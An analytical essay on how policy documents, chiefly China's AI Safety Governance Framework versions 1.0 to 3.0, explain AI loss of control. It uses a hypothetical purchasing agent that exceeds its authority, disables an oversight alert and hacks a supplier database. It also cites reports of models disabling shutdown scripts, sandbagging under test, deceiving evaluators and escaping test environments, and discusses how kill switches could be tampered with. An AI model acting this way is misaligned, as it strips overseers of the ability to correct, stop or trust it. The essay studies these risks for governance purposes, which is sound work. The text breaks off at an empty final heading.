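# How National Policy Documents Explain the Loss of Control of AI

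## Four causes of losing control, and the remedy each would call for

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers raised the subject first, and it now appears in laws, technical standards, government reports and summit declarations in China, Europe, the United States and Britain. Officials in these places broadly agree that losing control would be bad, but they disagree about how it would happen. Some fear a machine that becomes conscious, others a machine with the wrong goal, a machine that gathers power, or a society that gradually hands over its decisions. The disagreement matters because a measure that would prevent one of these may do nothing about another.

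Definitions also differ on how severe or lasting the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) describes the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment written for governments, applies the term only where a system operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An office that cannot switch off a faulty program for an afternoon arguably meets the first definition but falls far short of the second. Barrett and colleagues draw on safety engineering, where a controller keeps a process within safe bounds by observing it and acting on it,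 and control is lost once the process leaves those bounds. This can happen even if nothing breaks and every AI involved works exactly as its makers trained it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and through systems far less capable than a superintelligence. For example, a town whose food supply fails because an AI has disrupted the delivery schedules has lost control, even if anyone could switch the AI off. Most official texts concern particular systems, so a narrower definition based on whether a system obeys suits them, but the wider one is needed where people lose their influence even though every system still obeys.

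A hypothetical case helps distinguish the explanations. Suppose a group of hospitals has an AI agent buy its supplies. An agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks with tools as well as answer questions. This one is told to cut costs. It can compare prices, negotiate by email, place orders and sign contracts up to a spending limit, and the finance office scores it on the total of each quarter's invoices. After two years, spending has fallen by a fifth, but the hospitals have run out of spare ventilator parts and depend on one supplier. The agent renewed that supplier's contract on its own authority, and it has disabled an alert that should have reached the finance director. Nobody on the staff remembers how to place an order by hand. When the managers try to stop the agent, they find that doing so would also stop deliveries.

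### Consciousness

One explanation is that the purchasing agent became aware of itself as a being with its own interests and stopped taking orders.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, distinguishes several meanings of "awareness". Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in some state. Access consciousness is having information available to use and report on, and current AI systems may already have it to some degree. Self-consciousness is the ability to model oneself as one thing among others and to know that one has done so. Such a self-model may or may not come with subjective experience. An official text that warns of "self-awareness", the standard English rendering of the Chinese *ziwo yishi*, could therefore be referring to subjective experience or to a functional ability.

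The agent could escape the hospital's control without being conscious. To do so by its own efforts, it would have to represent the fact that someone can switch it off, tell the months when auditors are looking from the months when they are not, and plan its orders accordingly. Researchers call these abilities situational awareness. They test only behaviour, checking whether a model can report facts about itself, recognise whether it is under evaluation or in real use, and adjust what it does. None of these abilities requires experience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a completely unconscious system with these abilities could still scheme, which means feigning compliance while working towards something else. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues more generally that phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence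 vary independently. If so, a rise in capability is not evidence that a system has become conscious.

Experience would not be sufficient for a loss of control either. A machine that suffered but could not plan or access the ordering system would raise a serious ethical question, but the hospital could still unplug it. A philosopher who thinks that any rich enough self-model is conscious will object to separating experience from the self-model. But even on that view, the self-model would explain the loss of control, and it is the part that anyone can test.

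If felt experience were the cause, the remedy would be to watch for signs that a system was becoming conscious and to keep an emergency stop ready. The stop has some use whatever the cause, but watching for consciousness is harder to defend because experience cannot be measured from outside, and an empty store of ventilator parts does not show that a system has it. Where drafters mean the functional self-model, a more tractable remedy is to test whether a system behaves differently when it has reason to believe that nobody is checking.

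### A badly specified goal

Goal misspecification occurs when the objective a system is given or trained on differs from what its makers wanted, and the system pursues that objective as given. This can happen without the system becoming self-aware or disobeying instructions.

Designers usually want something that is hard to write down, so they choose a proxy they can measure. The proxy and the real aim rise together over the range of actions the designers had in mind. But the system searches a wider range and picks whatever scores highest on the proxy, which is often where the two diverge. Suppose *R* is the finance office's score and *V* measures what the hospitals want, both in thousands of euros. Renegotiating the contract for gloves saves 400 and harms nobody, so *R* = 400 and *V* = 400. Letting the spare parts run out saves 900 this year and costs 1,500 when ventilators fail the year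 after, so *R* = 900 and *V* = −600. An agent that maximises *R* lets the parts run out. A weaker agent might never have found that option, which is why more capability can make the results of a bad objective worse.

Small versions of this are common in experiments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top face at the moment of release, so it learned to turn the red block on end and let it fall. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a large version, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

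Goal misgeneralisation, a related cause, occurs when the score is sound but the training conditions are too narrow. In one experiment, an agent that was learning to open chests with keys also learned a goal of collecting keys. When it was put in a world with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The purchasing agent might likewise have learned to take the lowest bid during years when any supplier could deliver, and then kept doing so in a shortage.

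On this account, the managers should change the objective to count stock levels and breakdowns as well as invoices, and should test the agent under unusual conditions before and after they start relying on it. An emergency stop would limit the damage but would not prevent the next agent with the same objective from doing the same thing.

Thorstad doubts that such errors grow to catastrophic size in modern systems, because language models have a good grasp of what people mean. When Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, it rejected the mass infection and gave the right moral reasons. The reply shows that the model understood the intended goal, but a conversation cannot establish whether a model will act on that understanding once training has rewarded something else. Thorstad also grants that some misspecification and misgeneralisation will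 arise and escape detection. This concession lends little support to the claim that humanity faces ruin, but it gives a regulator most of what it needs under a definition of lost control as wide as the European one.

### The drive for power

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the third explanation its usual form, with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the plainest example, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Russell's phrase for it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Other examples are money, information and freedom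 from interference.

The purchasing agent can't cut costs if it is switched off. It can win larger discounts with a higher spending limit, and close contracts sooner if fewer people have to approve them. The same would be true of an agent told to buy the greenest supplies, or the most expensive ones. On this account, the renewed contract and the disabled alert look like steps that would have helped with almost any goal.

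Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. For an agent in a state *s*, the measure is

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

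Their theorems show that a state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of its possible shuffles favour the larger set of options as the smaller. For example, an agent might either be switched off or stay on and choose between two other final states. If three different rewards are assigned to these three states at random, "off" has the highest reward a third of the time. A far-sighted agent would thus avoid shutdown in two cases out of three, and that share grows with every further option that staying on keeps open.

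The main objection is that showing power is useful does not show that an agent will pursue it, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Shuffling rewards does not show that an agent will pursue power either. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, we can imagine a counterpart with the two values swapped, but that does not help us predict what this person will do. Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, from which there is no return. Turner's theorem would then imply that most agents tend to go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to fix or counting states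 is a poor way to predict behaviour.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney proves that, on several reasonable definitions, power is a convergent goal for agents that maximise expected utility and whose final goals are unknown. But for many pairs of situations, these definitions don't settle which one gives an agent more power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will mainly want protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor will want the means to reach the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. Gallow, who also tested the thesis with decision theory, accepts some convergent goals but, on Tarsney's reading, not power. Tarsney argues that the prediction that agents will seek power is much firmer when near-absolute power is within their reach. It may be of little use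 in a crowded world where grabbing power is risky and takes many resources.

That result supports limiting an agent's resources and permissions better than the original argument did. Such limits directly restrict how much power the agent can gain: a spending ceiling it cannot change, no access to the alert system, a human signature on any exclusive contract, and a shutdown switch that does not run through its own software. They do not depend on knowing the agent's goals, so a hospital can adopt them before the philosophical debate is settled. Training an agent not to seek power is less reliable. Power-seeking often brings results that evaluators reward, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalizing it may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring.

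### Gradual disempowerment

The fourth explanation involves no rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. Deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy help keep them that way, and so, less obviously, does the fact that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a standing reason to keep them reasonably content.

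AI that does the work more cheaply removes this reason. It also weakens the deliberate acts, since people whose labour nobody needs have less to bargain with. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently. Competition speeds up the change, because a company or country that waits for slow human decisions falls behind one that does not. Losses also spread from one domain to another, because economic power brings political influence, which is used to rewrite the economic rules. Even if each AI has followed its local instructions throughout, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly without the means to survive.

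In the hospitals, the finance office stopped reading the orders because they were nearly always fine. The experienced buyers retired and nobody replaced them. Other hospitals did the same, and suppliers brought in AI sales agents that dealt only with other AI agents. The managers could have intervened at any point but had no particular reason to. Official scientific reports call this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which the AI undermines human control.

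The remedy is to keep people and institutions involved in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, restricting AI's influence and strengthening people's. In the hospitals, staff might still place some of the orders themselves, approvers might have the time and knowledge to refuse, and a rule might cover the whole sector so that no hospital loses money by keeping its buyers. Testing the agent before release would find nothing wrong with it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the risk management downstream, in how a society adopts AI and supports people whose work it replaces.

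*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that its writer presents as rough notes, makes the most searching criticism. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend, or end with a few people holding power rather than everyone losing it. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Heads of government and of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay estimates that scenarios in which all humans lose out even though engineers have solved alignment are roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects as a sociologist that every feedback loop in the scenario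 makes matters worse, as though societies could slide towards ruin without organised opposition.

Ownership and taxes are weaker protection than the essay suggests, though. They work only while a state enforces them, and it is disputed whether a state would keep doing so for citizens it no longer needs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar argument against relying on law. If institutions can bind an AI, the question becomes whether the people enforcing the rules are aligned. The point about concentration is harder to answer. If the hospital board keeps its say while patients and staff lose theirs, the remedy has to include checks on the people who own and direct the AI, and human sign-off by the board will not provide those checks.

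### When causes combine

The four accounts lead to different measures, and for each there is a plausible measure that would leave the cause in place.

| Named cause | Remedy that follows | Remedy that would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Watching for awakening; an emergency stop | A revised objective, which an awakened system might ignore |
| Goal misspecification | Better objectives; testing | Watching for awakening |
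| Power-seeking | Limits on resources and permissions | Penalties in training that teach concealment |
| Gradual disempowerment | People and institutions kept in the decisions | A stop button that nobody can afford to press |

A real case can combine several of these causes, with one as the trigger and another as the means. The invoice score may have set the purchasing agent on its course, while the exclusive contract and the disabled alert let it continue, and nobody noticed because the experienced buyers had left. A functional self-model would have helped the agent behave well in the months when auditors came. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes gradual disempowerment as most plausible when AI is somewhat misaligned without seeking power and companies compete to deploy it regardless.

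For this reason, a policy document can reasonably propose a remedy that does not address the cause it names. A spending ceiling contains an agent that pursues a bad score, even though it does not correct the score. A measure should be judged by whether it interrupts some step in the document's own account of how control is lost. If the document describes a machine that awakens, seizes computing power and resists shutdown, access limits are a reasonable remedy because they can block the seizure. If it describes only the awakening, access limits address a step that the document leaves out.

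### What different documents can show

Officials within a state hold different views and write for different purposes. Binding law is the best evidence of what a government takes seriously, because duties and fines cost somebody money and lawmakers had to overcome the resistance this caused. It is weaker evidence of what lawmakers think would cause a loss of control. Members of a coalition can vote for a compulsory shutdown mechanism while disagreeing about why it would be needed, and drafters often leave the explanation out or put it in a non-binding preamble.

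Committees of engineers, many of them company employees, write most technical standards, and compliance is often voluntary. A standard shows which measures specialists think an inspector could check. It may omit a cause only because nobody knows how to measure it. A standard is stronger evidence of the state's own view when a ministry issues it or a law refers to it.

Scientific reports commissioned by governments usually contain the fullest explanation of how control could be lost, because their writers have to argue for their claims and cite sources. But commissioning a report does not mean that a government endorses it. The report shows what officials were told, and only a later law or budget can show that they acted on it.

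Where each signatory can block a phrase, a declaration's final wording is what all of them could tolerate, so a cause it omits may have been one country's chief concern. A specific cause that remains after negotiation is more informative, though signing the declaration still commits a country to little. A voluntary framework from a single government falls somewhere between a declaration and a standard, because the government did not need foreign agreement on the wording but companies do not have to comply. When the same government warns of machine consciousness in a voluntary framework and requires a shutdown mechanism by statute, the statute is a much better guide to what it is prepared to enforce, but the framework may be the only clue to its reasons.

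## China's 2024 and 2025 frameworks and the fear of a self-aware AI

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a set of Chinese guidelines that warns, among many other things, of an AI that becomes self-aware. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The national computer emergency response centre, also under the Administration, brought in research institutes, universities and companies for the 2025 version. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments.

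Companies do not have to follow the framework. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described the first version as non-binding guidance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the second among voluntary initiatives. But such guidance can lead to firmer rules. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second version came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. When the third version appeared in 2026, the law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies against, according to CCTV News (2026) in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*.

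### One sentence in 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from applying it. The last entry in the second group, section 3.2.4(c), concerns AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". It is listed under ethical risks, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order, and is one sentence long. The committee writes that, as AI develops quickly, there is a risk that it will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from people.

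Self-awareness is third of the five items, which read more like a list of dangers than a sequence of events, since no "then" or "therefore" joins them. In a list, self-awareness is one danger among several and isn't presented as the cause of any other. Even if the items were a sequence, the AI would gather resources and copy itself before becoming self-aware, so self-awareness could explain only the last two steps. The only cause given in the sentence is the speed of technical progress, which might explain how an AI becomes able to seize control but not why it would try.

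The sentence would be close to Bostrom's account of power-seeking if it left out self-awareness, since copying itself is one way for a system to survive a shutdown. But it describes the behaviour without mentioning any goal that the behaviour would serve, so it includes neither Bostrom's reasoning nor the idea of a badly specified goal.

The phrase "loss of control" appears earlier in the document in a more ordinary sense. In an entry on AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and traffic, the committee warns that systems may degrade, stop working or go out of control because of improper use or an outside attack, which are causes an engineer could investigate.

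### The countermeasure in the closing table

Version 1.0 ends with a table that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. TC260 gives one technical countermeasure for uncontrollable AI, section 4.2.4(b). Under this section, AI systems should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" if they are used in key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

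The measure could interrupt the final step of the scenario in some places. If an AI that ran part of a power grid tried to take the grid over, operators with a working emergency control could cut it off. The earlier steps are harder to stop because they depend on what an AI can do, and the measure applies only to AI used in the listed sectors. It does not cover a powerful model that is still in a developer's laboratory or working in an online shop. If such a model copied itself to rented servers, an emergency switch at the power company would not stop the copies. The measure also provides no way to tell whether a system has become self-aware.

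The governance column is somewhat better. It recommends one set of policies for all application risks, including a tiered system under which the authorities would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold. Those systems would need safety protection from design through maintenance. A capability threshold makes sense if the fear is that an AI will become too capable. But the same policies are also meant to deal with leaked office secrets and fake news, so it is hard to tell from them what the drafters thought would keep an AI from seizing control.

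Other measures in version 1.0 would bear on the scenario more directly, but the committee attached them to other problems.

| Measure in version 1.0 | Where the committee puts it | What it could do about uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| No services beyond a preset scope | Crime and misuse of dual-use technology | Limit the resources an AI can acquire |
| Better explainability, and research on it | Opaque models and unreliable output | Help people notice a dangerous plan early |
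| Alignment algorithms | Developers' guidelines, in a clause on bias and values | Make an AI less inclined to seek power |
| Human authorisation and control | Guidelines for users in key sectors | Keep people in a position to refuse |

Of these, alignment comes closest to being a second countermeasure. TC260 asks developers to devise "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. Because the committee classifies uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, the clause could cover it on a generous reading. But the clause mentions bias first, and the closing table omits the developers' guidelines.

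These pairings are weak evidence because the table is rough. It pairs malfunctioning AI in finance and transport with tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. It also pairs changing views of employment and childbearing with emergency controls, which could not reverse such changes. The drafters may simply have matched headings. They had two technical measures for ethical risks, and one deals with discrimination, so only emergency control was left for an AI out of control. If so, the table shows that the committee had no specific remedy in 2024, not that it considered an emergency switch sufficient.

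### The leap and the awakening

The second version, published on 15 September 2025, added a third group of risks, called derivative risks. SESEC, a European office that tracks Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that these are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. The second version also added a sudden leap in intelligence as a trigger in the self-awareness entry, and moved self-awareness from the entry's text into its heading.

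The Chinese and English texts differ in ways that change the apparent cause. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, prints both. The Chinese entry is again a string of clauses. It says it cannot be ruled out that AI will make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, produce self-awareness and seek external power, which brings a risk that it will contend with people for control. The English version splits this in two and adds causal links. The leap comes first, "enabling" the AI to acquire resources, replicate and develop self-awareness, and this "could drive AI to seek external power".

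English readers therefore get a theory in which greater intelligence produces self-awareness and other changes, which push the AI towards power. Chinese readers could infer the same theory from the order of the clauses, but the wording does not require it. Another English translation, in Jiang's (2025) *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, keeps the plain list. It also keeps the caution that such a leap "cannot be excluded", where the Tsinghua centre's translation has only "may".

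The headings also differ. The Tsinghua centre's English version is "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control". The Chinese heading uses *juexing* (awakening), which sounds more like fiction than "emergence", but it also puts *ziwo yishi* (self-awareness) in quotation marks, which the English omits. The committee may have been borrowing a popular expression without fully endorsing it, but the sentence under the heading uses the term without quotation marks.

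*Ziwo* means "self", and *yishi* can mean either awareness or consciousness. Lin Zuoquan's (2025) introductory essay on artificial consciousness, *人工意识*, gives the usual definition of *yishi* as a person's awareness of their own existence, mental activity and surroundings, together with subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon. "Self-awareness" is a fair translation of *ziwo yishi*, but it emphasises awareness over subjective experience. The passage doesn't define the term in either language. The Chinese word for the "power" that the AI seeks, *quanli*, is less ambiguous. It means authority, a narrower idea than the ability to achieve many goals that Turner and colleagues measured.

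At least one researcher at a Chinese state institute has since explained runaway behaviour without assuming that AI has become self-aware. In October 2026, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology discussed recent cases of AI models overstepping their limits in *AI越界警示* (2026), an article carried by the state news agency Xinhua. Hu wrote that the cases did not show that AI had a consciousness of its own. Hu partly blamed training that rewards a model for finishing its task without sufficiently constraining how it does so, which is close to goal misspecification. Hu added that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm even if it does not prove a humanlike intention.

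### The remedies of 2025

Version 2.0 changed the proposed remedies for loss of control more than the explanation of how it could happen. It introduced a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", which TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) retains. The principle calls for keeping AI under human control at all times and strictly preventing runaway risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory whom Jiang quotes, saw this as a change of aim from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

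The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer report that, for extreme situations, the committee suggests "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which halt a system when a set condition is met or an operator triggers them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, links both mechanisms to highly autonomous operations and says the framework mandates them, although the framework is voluntary guidance. According to the extracts in Tsinghua CISS, the framework also advises developers to test their models regularly for signs that the models could escape control. The committee now grades risk on five levels according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how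 widely they use it.

These measures are better suited to a leap in intelligence than to an AI becoming self-aware. Regular tests can reveal a jump in ability, and a grading system that includes intelligence as a criterion gives a regulator grounds to treat an improved model more strictly even if its use has not changed. The 2024 emergency controls applied only by sector. However, regular tests could miss a "sudden" leap that happens between them, leaving the model unexamined during the period that matters most. Developers would therefore need to test during training and before each release as well as at fixed intervals.

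A circuit breaker is a sensible choice for a committee that is unsure of the cause. But the committee says the AI may copy itself before it tries to take control, so the breaker has to trip early. If the breaker is automatic, someone must choose a condition that software can detect, such as an attempt to obtain new passwords or to move the model's files to another server. Self-awareness wouldn't work as a condition because nobody has a way to detect it. The AI must also be unable to disable the breaker. The *Singapore Consensus* cites advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to run kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with.

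Final human authority limits what an AI may do without approval, which would slow a system that was gathering influence by permitted means. An AI that ignored the rule would have to be stopped some other way. The rule also provides no real check if officials approve every request.

### Work and dependence

Version 2.0 also contains much of what an account of gradual disempowerment would need. The committee warns that capital, technology and data are becoming more important in the economy while the value of labour falls, along with demand for traditional work. According to Sheehan and Singer, it worries that reliance on AI tools could weaken people's "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". Jiang quotes another warning that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI products, which then shape their behaviour. The first version had only an ambiguous line about changing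 views of employment, childbearing and education.

Kulveit and colleagues would count these trends as steps towards losing control. In the passages quoted by Jiang and by Sheehan and Singer, the committee describes the falling value of labour as a disruption of the economic order, and emotional dependence as a source of social and ethical risks. Jiang discusses both under derivative risks, alongside the self-aware AI, but the quoted passages do not connect either to a loss of control.

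If dependence on AI is a route to losing control, a rule that people make the final decision needs a second rule that keeps them competent to make it. TC260's 2024 guidelines contained the beginnings of one. The committee advised users in key sectors to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, to record cases in which people rejected the AI's decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. But it presented this advice as good practice for users, and its table did not list it as a remedy for uncontrollable AI.

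### A definition without self-awareness

Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing. In a glossary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, dated 28 December 2025, Li derived a working definition from the ordinary meaning of the term and the self-awareness passage in version 2.0, which Li called a "useful reference". Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

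The definition no longer mentions self-awareness, the leap, the copying or the struggle for power. Its first half covers a badly specified goal, and its second half covers people who depend on a system too much to supervise it, even if the system does exactly what they asked. The hospitals' purchasing agent would meet both halves. A chatbot that makes up a reference its user cannot check would arguably meet them too, because the definition sets no minimum for how serious or lasting the failure must be.

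Li treats the passage as a description of an AI out of control and keeps only the part about control in the definition. This suggests that a Chinese specialist can use the framework without believing that AI will become self-aware, although leaving self-awareness out of a definition does not mean rejecting it as a cause. Li also quotes a separate white paper on AI agents that attributes "behavioral loss of control" to a mismatched objective function (goal misspecification), failures of resource management and evolutionary drift.

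The glossary shows that Version 2.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" for knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that terrorists might obtain through AI. In this sense, people lose control of the knowledge, though the AI may be working normally. Some of the measures that Li lists under loss of control, such as tighter rules on the end use of AI in weapons-related fields, address this kind of misuse and would do little about an AI that acted on its own.

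Finally, Li borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. By analogy, a company that sets an agent's tasks but does not order each step would have overall control without effective control. The analogy helps distinguish degrees of control, but courts use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what others did. A company might be responsible for an agent it can no longer stop, so a policy against loss of control also has to address whether the agent can be stopped.

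### A domestic or a foreign audience

The self-awareness passage is better evidence of what Chinese officials expect to act on if the committee wrote it for Chinese ministries and companies than if it wrote mainly for foreigners. The dramatic language about human survival might be diplomacy if it was meant for a foreign audience.

Several facts suggest that the framework was meant for a foreign audience. TC260 states that it drew up version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, and to build agreement among governments and international organisations. Both versions came with an English translation. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the English pages of *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin Yuchen (2025) described the second version as a guideline for cooperation between countries.

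Sheehan and Singer conclude that the audience for version 2.0 is mainly domestic. China released it during its own cybersecurity week, but used the United Nations General Assembly the following week to launch a different AI initiative. The first version had already led to Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also supports the domestic reading. It argues that the Cyberspace Administration has held back from new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses the annual updates to keep its influence over the field.

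The domestic reading is the more convincing one for the framework as a whole, but it is less certain for the self-awareness passage, which covers one of nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer themselves point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. The standards they cite as results of the framework cover content labels and risk grading, not AI that copies itself or seeks power.

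## China's 2026 framework and its rules for AI agents

The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework now lists one form of loss of control as an ordinary fault of AI models, three entries below made-up answers. TC260 released this version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the drafters. Like its predecessors, the framework is voluntary guidance.

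In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that the emphasis changed because large models used to answer questions and agents now carry out tasks. An agent's actions on a network can therefore affect the physical world, whereas earlier internet regulation dealt mostly with real-world conduct and information that people had moved online. The committee gave agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls) separate headings.

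### A fault in the model

Entry 2.1.1(d) concerns behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a box under the entry, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment to improve their scores.

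The 2024 sentence about an AI that acquires resources and becomes self-aware already covered some of this behaviour, but the 2026 framework gives a new reason for it. In 2024 the committee did not say why an AI would want power, and the English text of 2025 attributed this partly to self-awareness. In the 2026 framework, a model breaks rules because doing so helps it finish an assigned task. On this account, the hospitals' purchasing agent needed no interests of its own to disable the alert to the finance director. It did so because the alert was slowing down cheaper orders.

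The behaviour alone cannot prove the committee's new explanation, because a conscious machine that wanted to survive might also disable a shutdown script. But the task is enough to explain the reported cases. Developers can also test this explanation, since changing the task or how they score it should change the behaviour, whereas nobody knows what change to expect if the cause were an awakening.

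The committee groups risks by three views of AI. As a product of information technology, AI has defects, which the committee calls inherent risks. As a tool, it is open to misuse, and as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it disrupts society. Self-awareness was classed as an ethical risk in 2024 and a derivative risk in 2025. Unexpected behaviour is now classed as an inherent risk, which makes it a problem for the developer to find and repair even if no customer misuses the product.

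### A legitimate task that leads to an attack

The committee applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity in entry 2.2.3(c). An agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form its own intention to attack and carry the attack out. In severe cases, this could cause a widespread, unforeseen incident. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers that a supplier keeps its lowest prices in a database behind a weak password. The hospitals only asked the agent to save money, but it breaks into the database because knowing those prices would help it negotiate. The "intention" to attack arises partway through the job, as a means of saving money.

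TC260 then describes the conditions that make this possible. Models are quickly getting better at working with code and planning over long periods. People give agents permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on a model's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the live monitoring of its actions are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. This account is much fuller than the one-sentence scenarios of 2024 and 2025, and each condition suggests something a developer could do.

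Of the four causes, goal misspecification fits best. The hospitals wanted to save money lawfully, but the score counted only savings, so the agent had no reason to stop at the password. An objective that leaves out limits its makers took for granted differs from the one they wanted, so the fault is hard to place in the means alone, even though the committee calls the task legitimate.

The next step is power-seeking, in which the agent gathers permissions and resources because they help with the task. The committee makes a weaker claim than Bostrom did. It warns that a model may behave this way while pursuing a task, but it does not argue that nearly every goal would lead to this behavior or that the agent would keep accumulating power afterwards.

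Entry 2.1.1(b) adds another cause, insufficient safety alignment in training, which leaves a model with a poor understanding of the rules it is supposed to follow. Under 2.2.1(b), an agent may misread what people want or deviate from its intended course because its planning is limited, its surroundings have changed or an outsider has interfered with it. Failure caused by changed surroundings resembles goal misgeneralisation. Outside interference is a separate problem that calls for ordinary security, since an agent with a perfect objective could still follow instructions planted by an attacker.

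None of these entries depends on consciousness, but a model that lowers its performance after recognising a test needs a functional self-model, which may be what *ziwo yishi* meant in the earlier versions. The committee now describes the ability without using the term.

### Self-improvement and escape from human control

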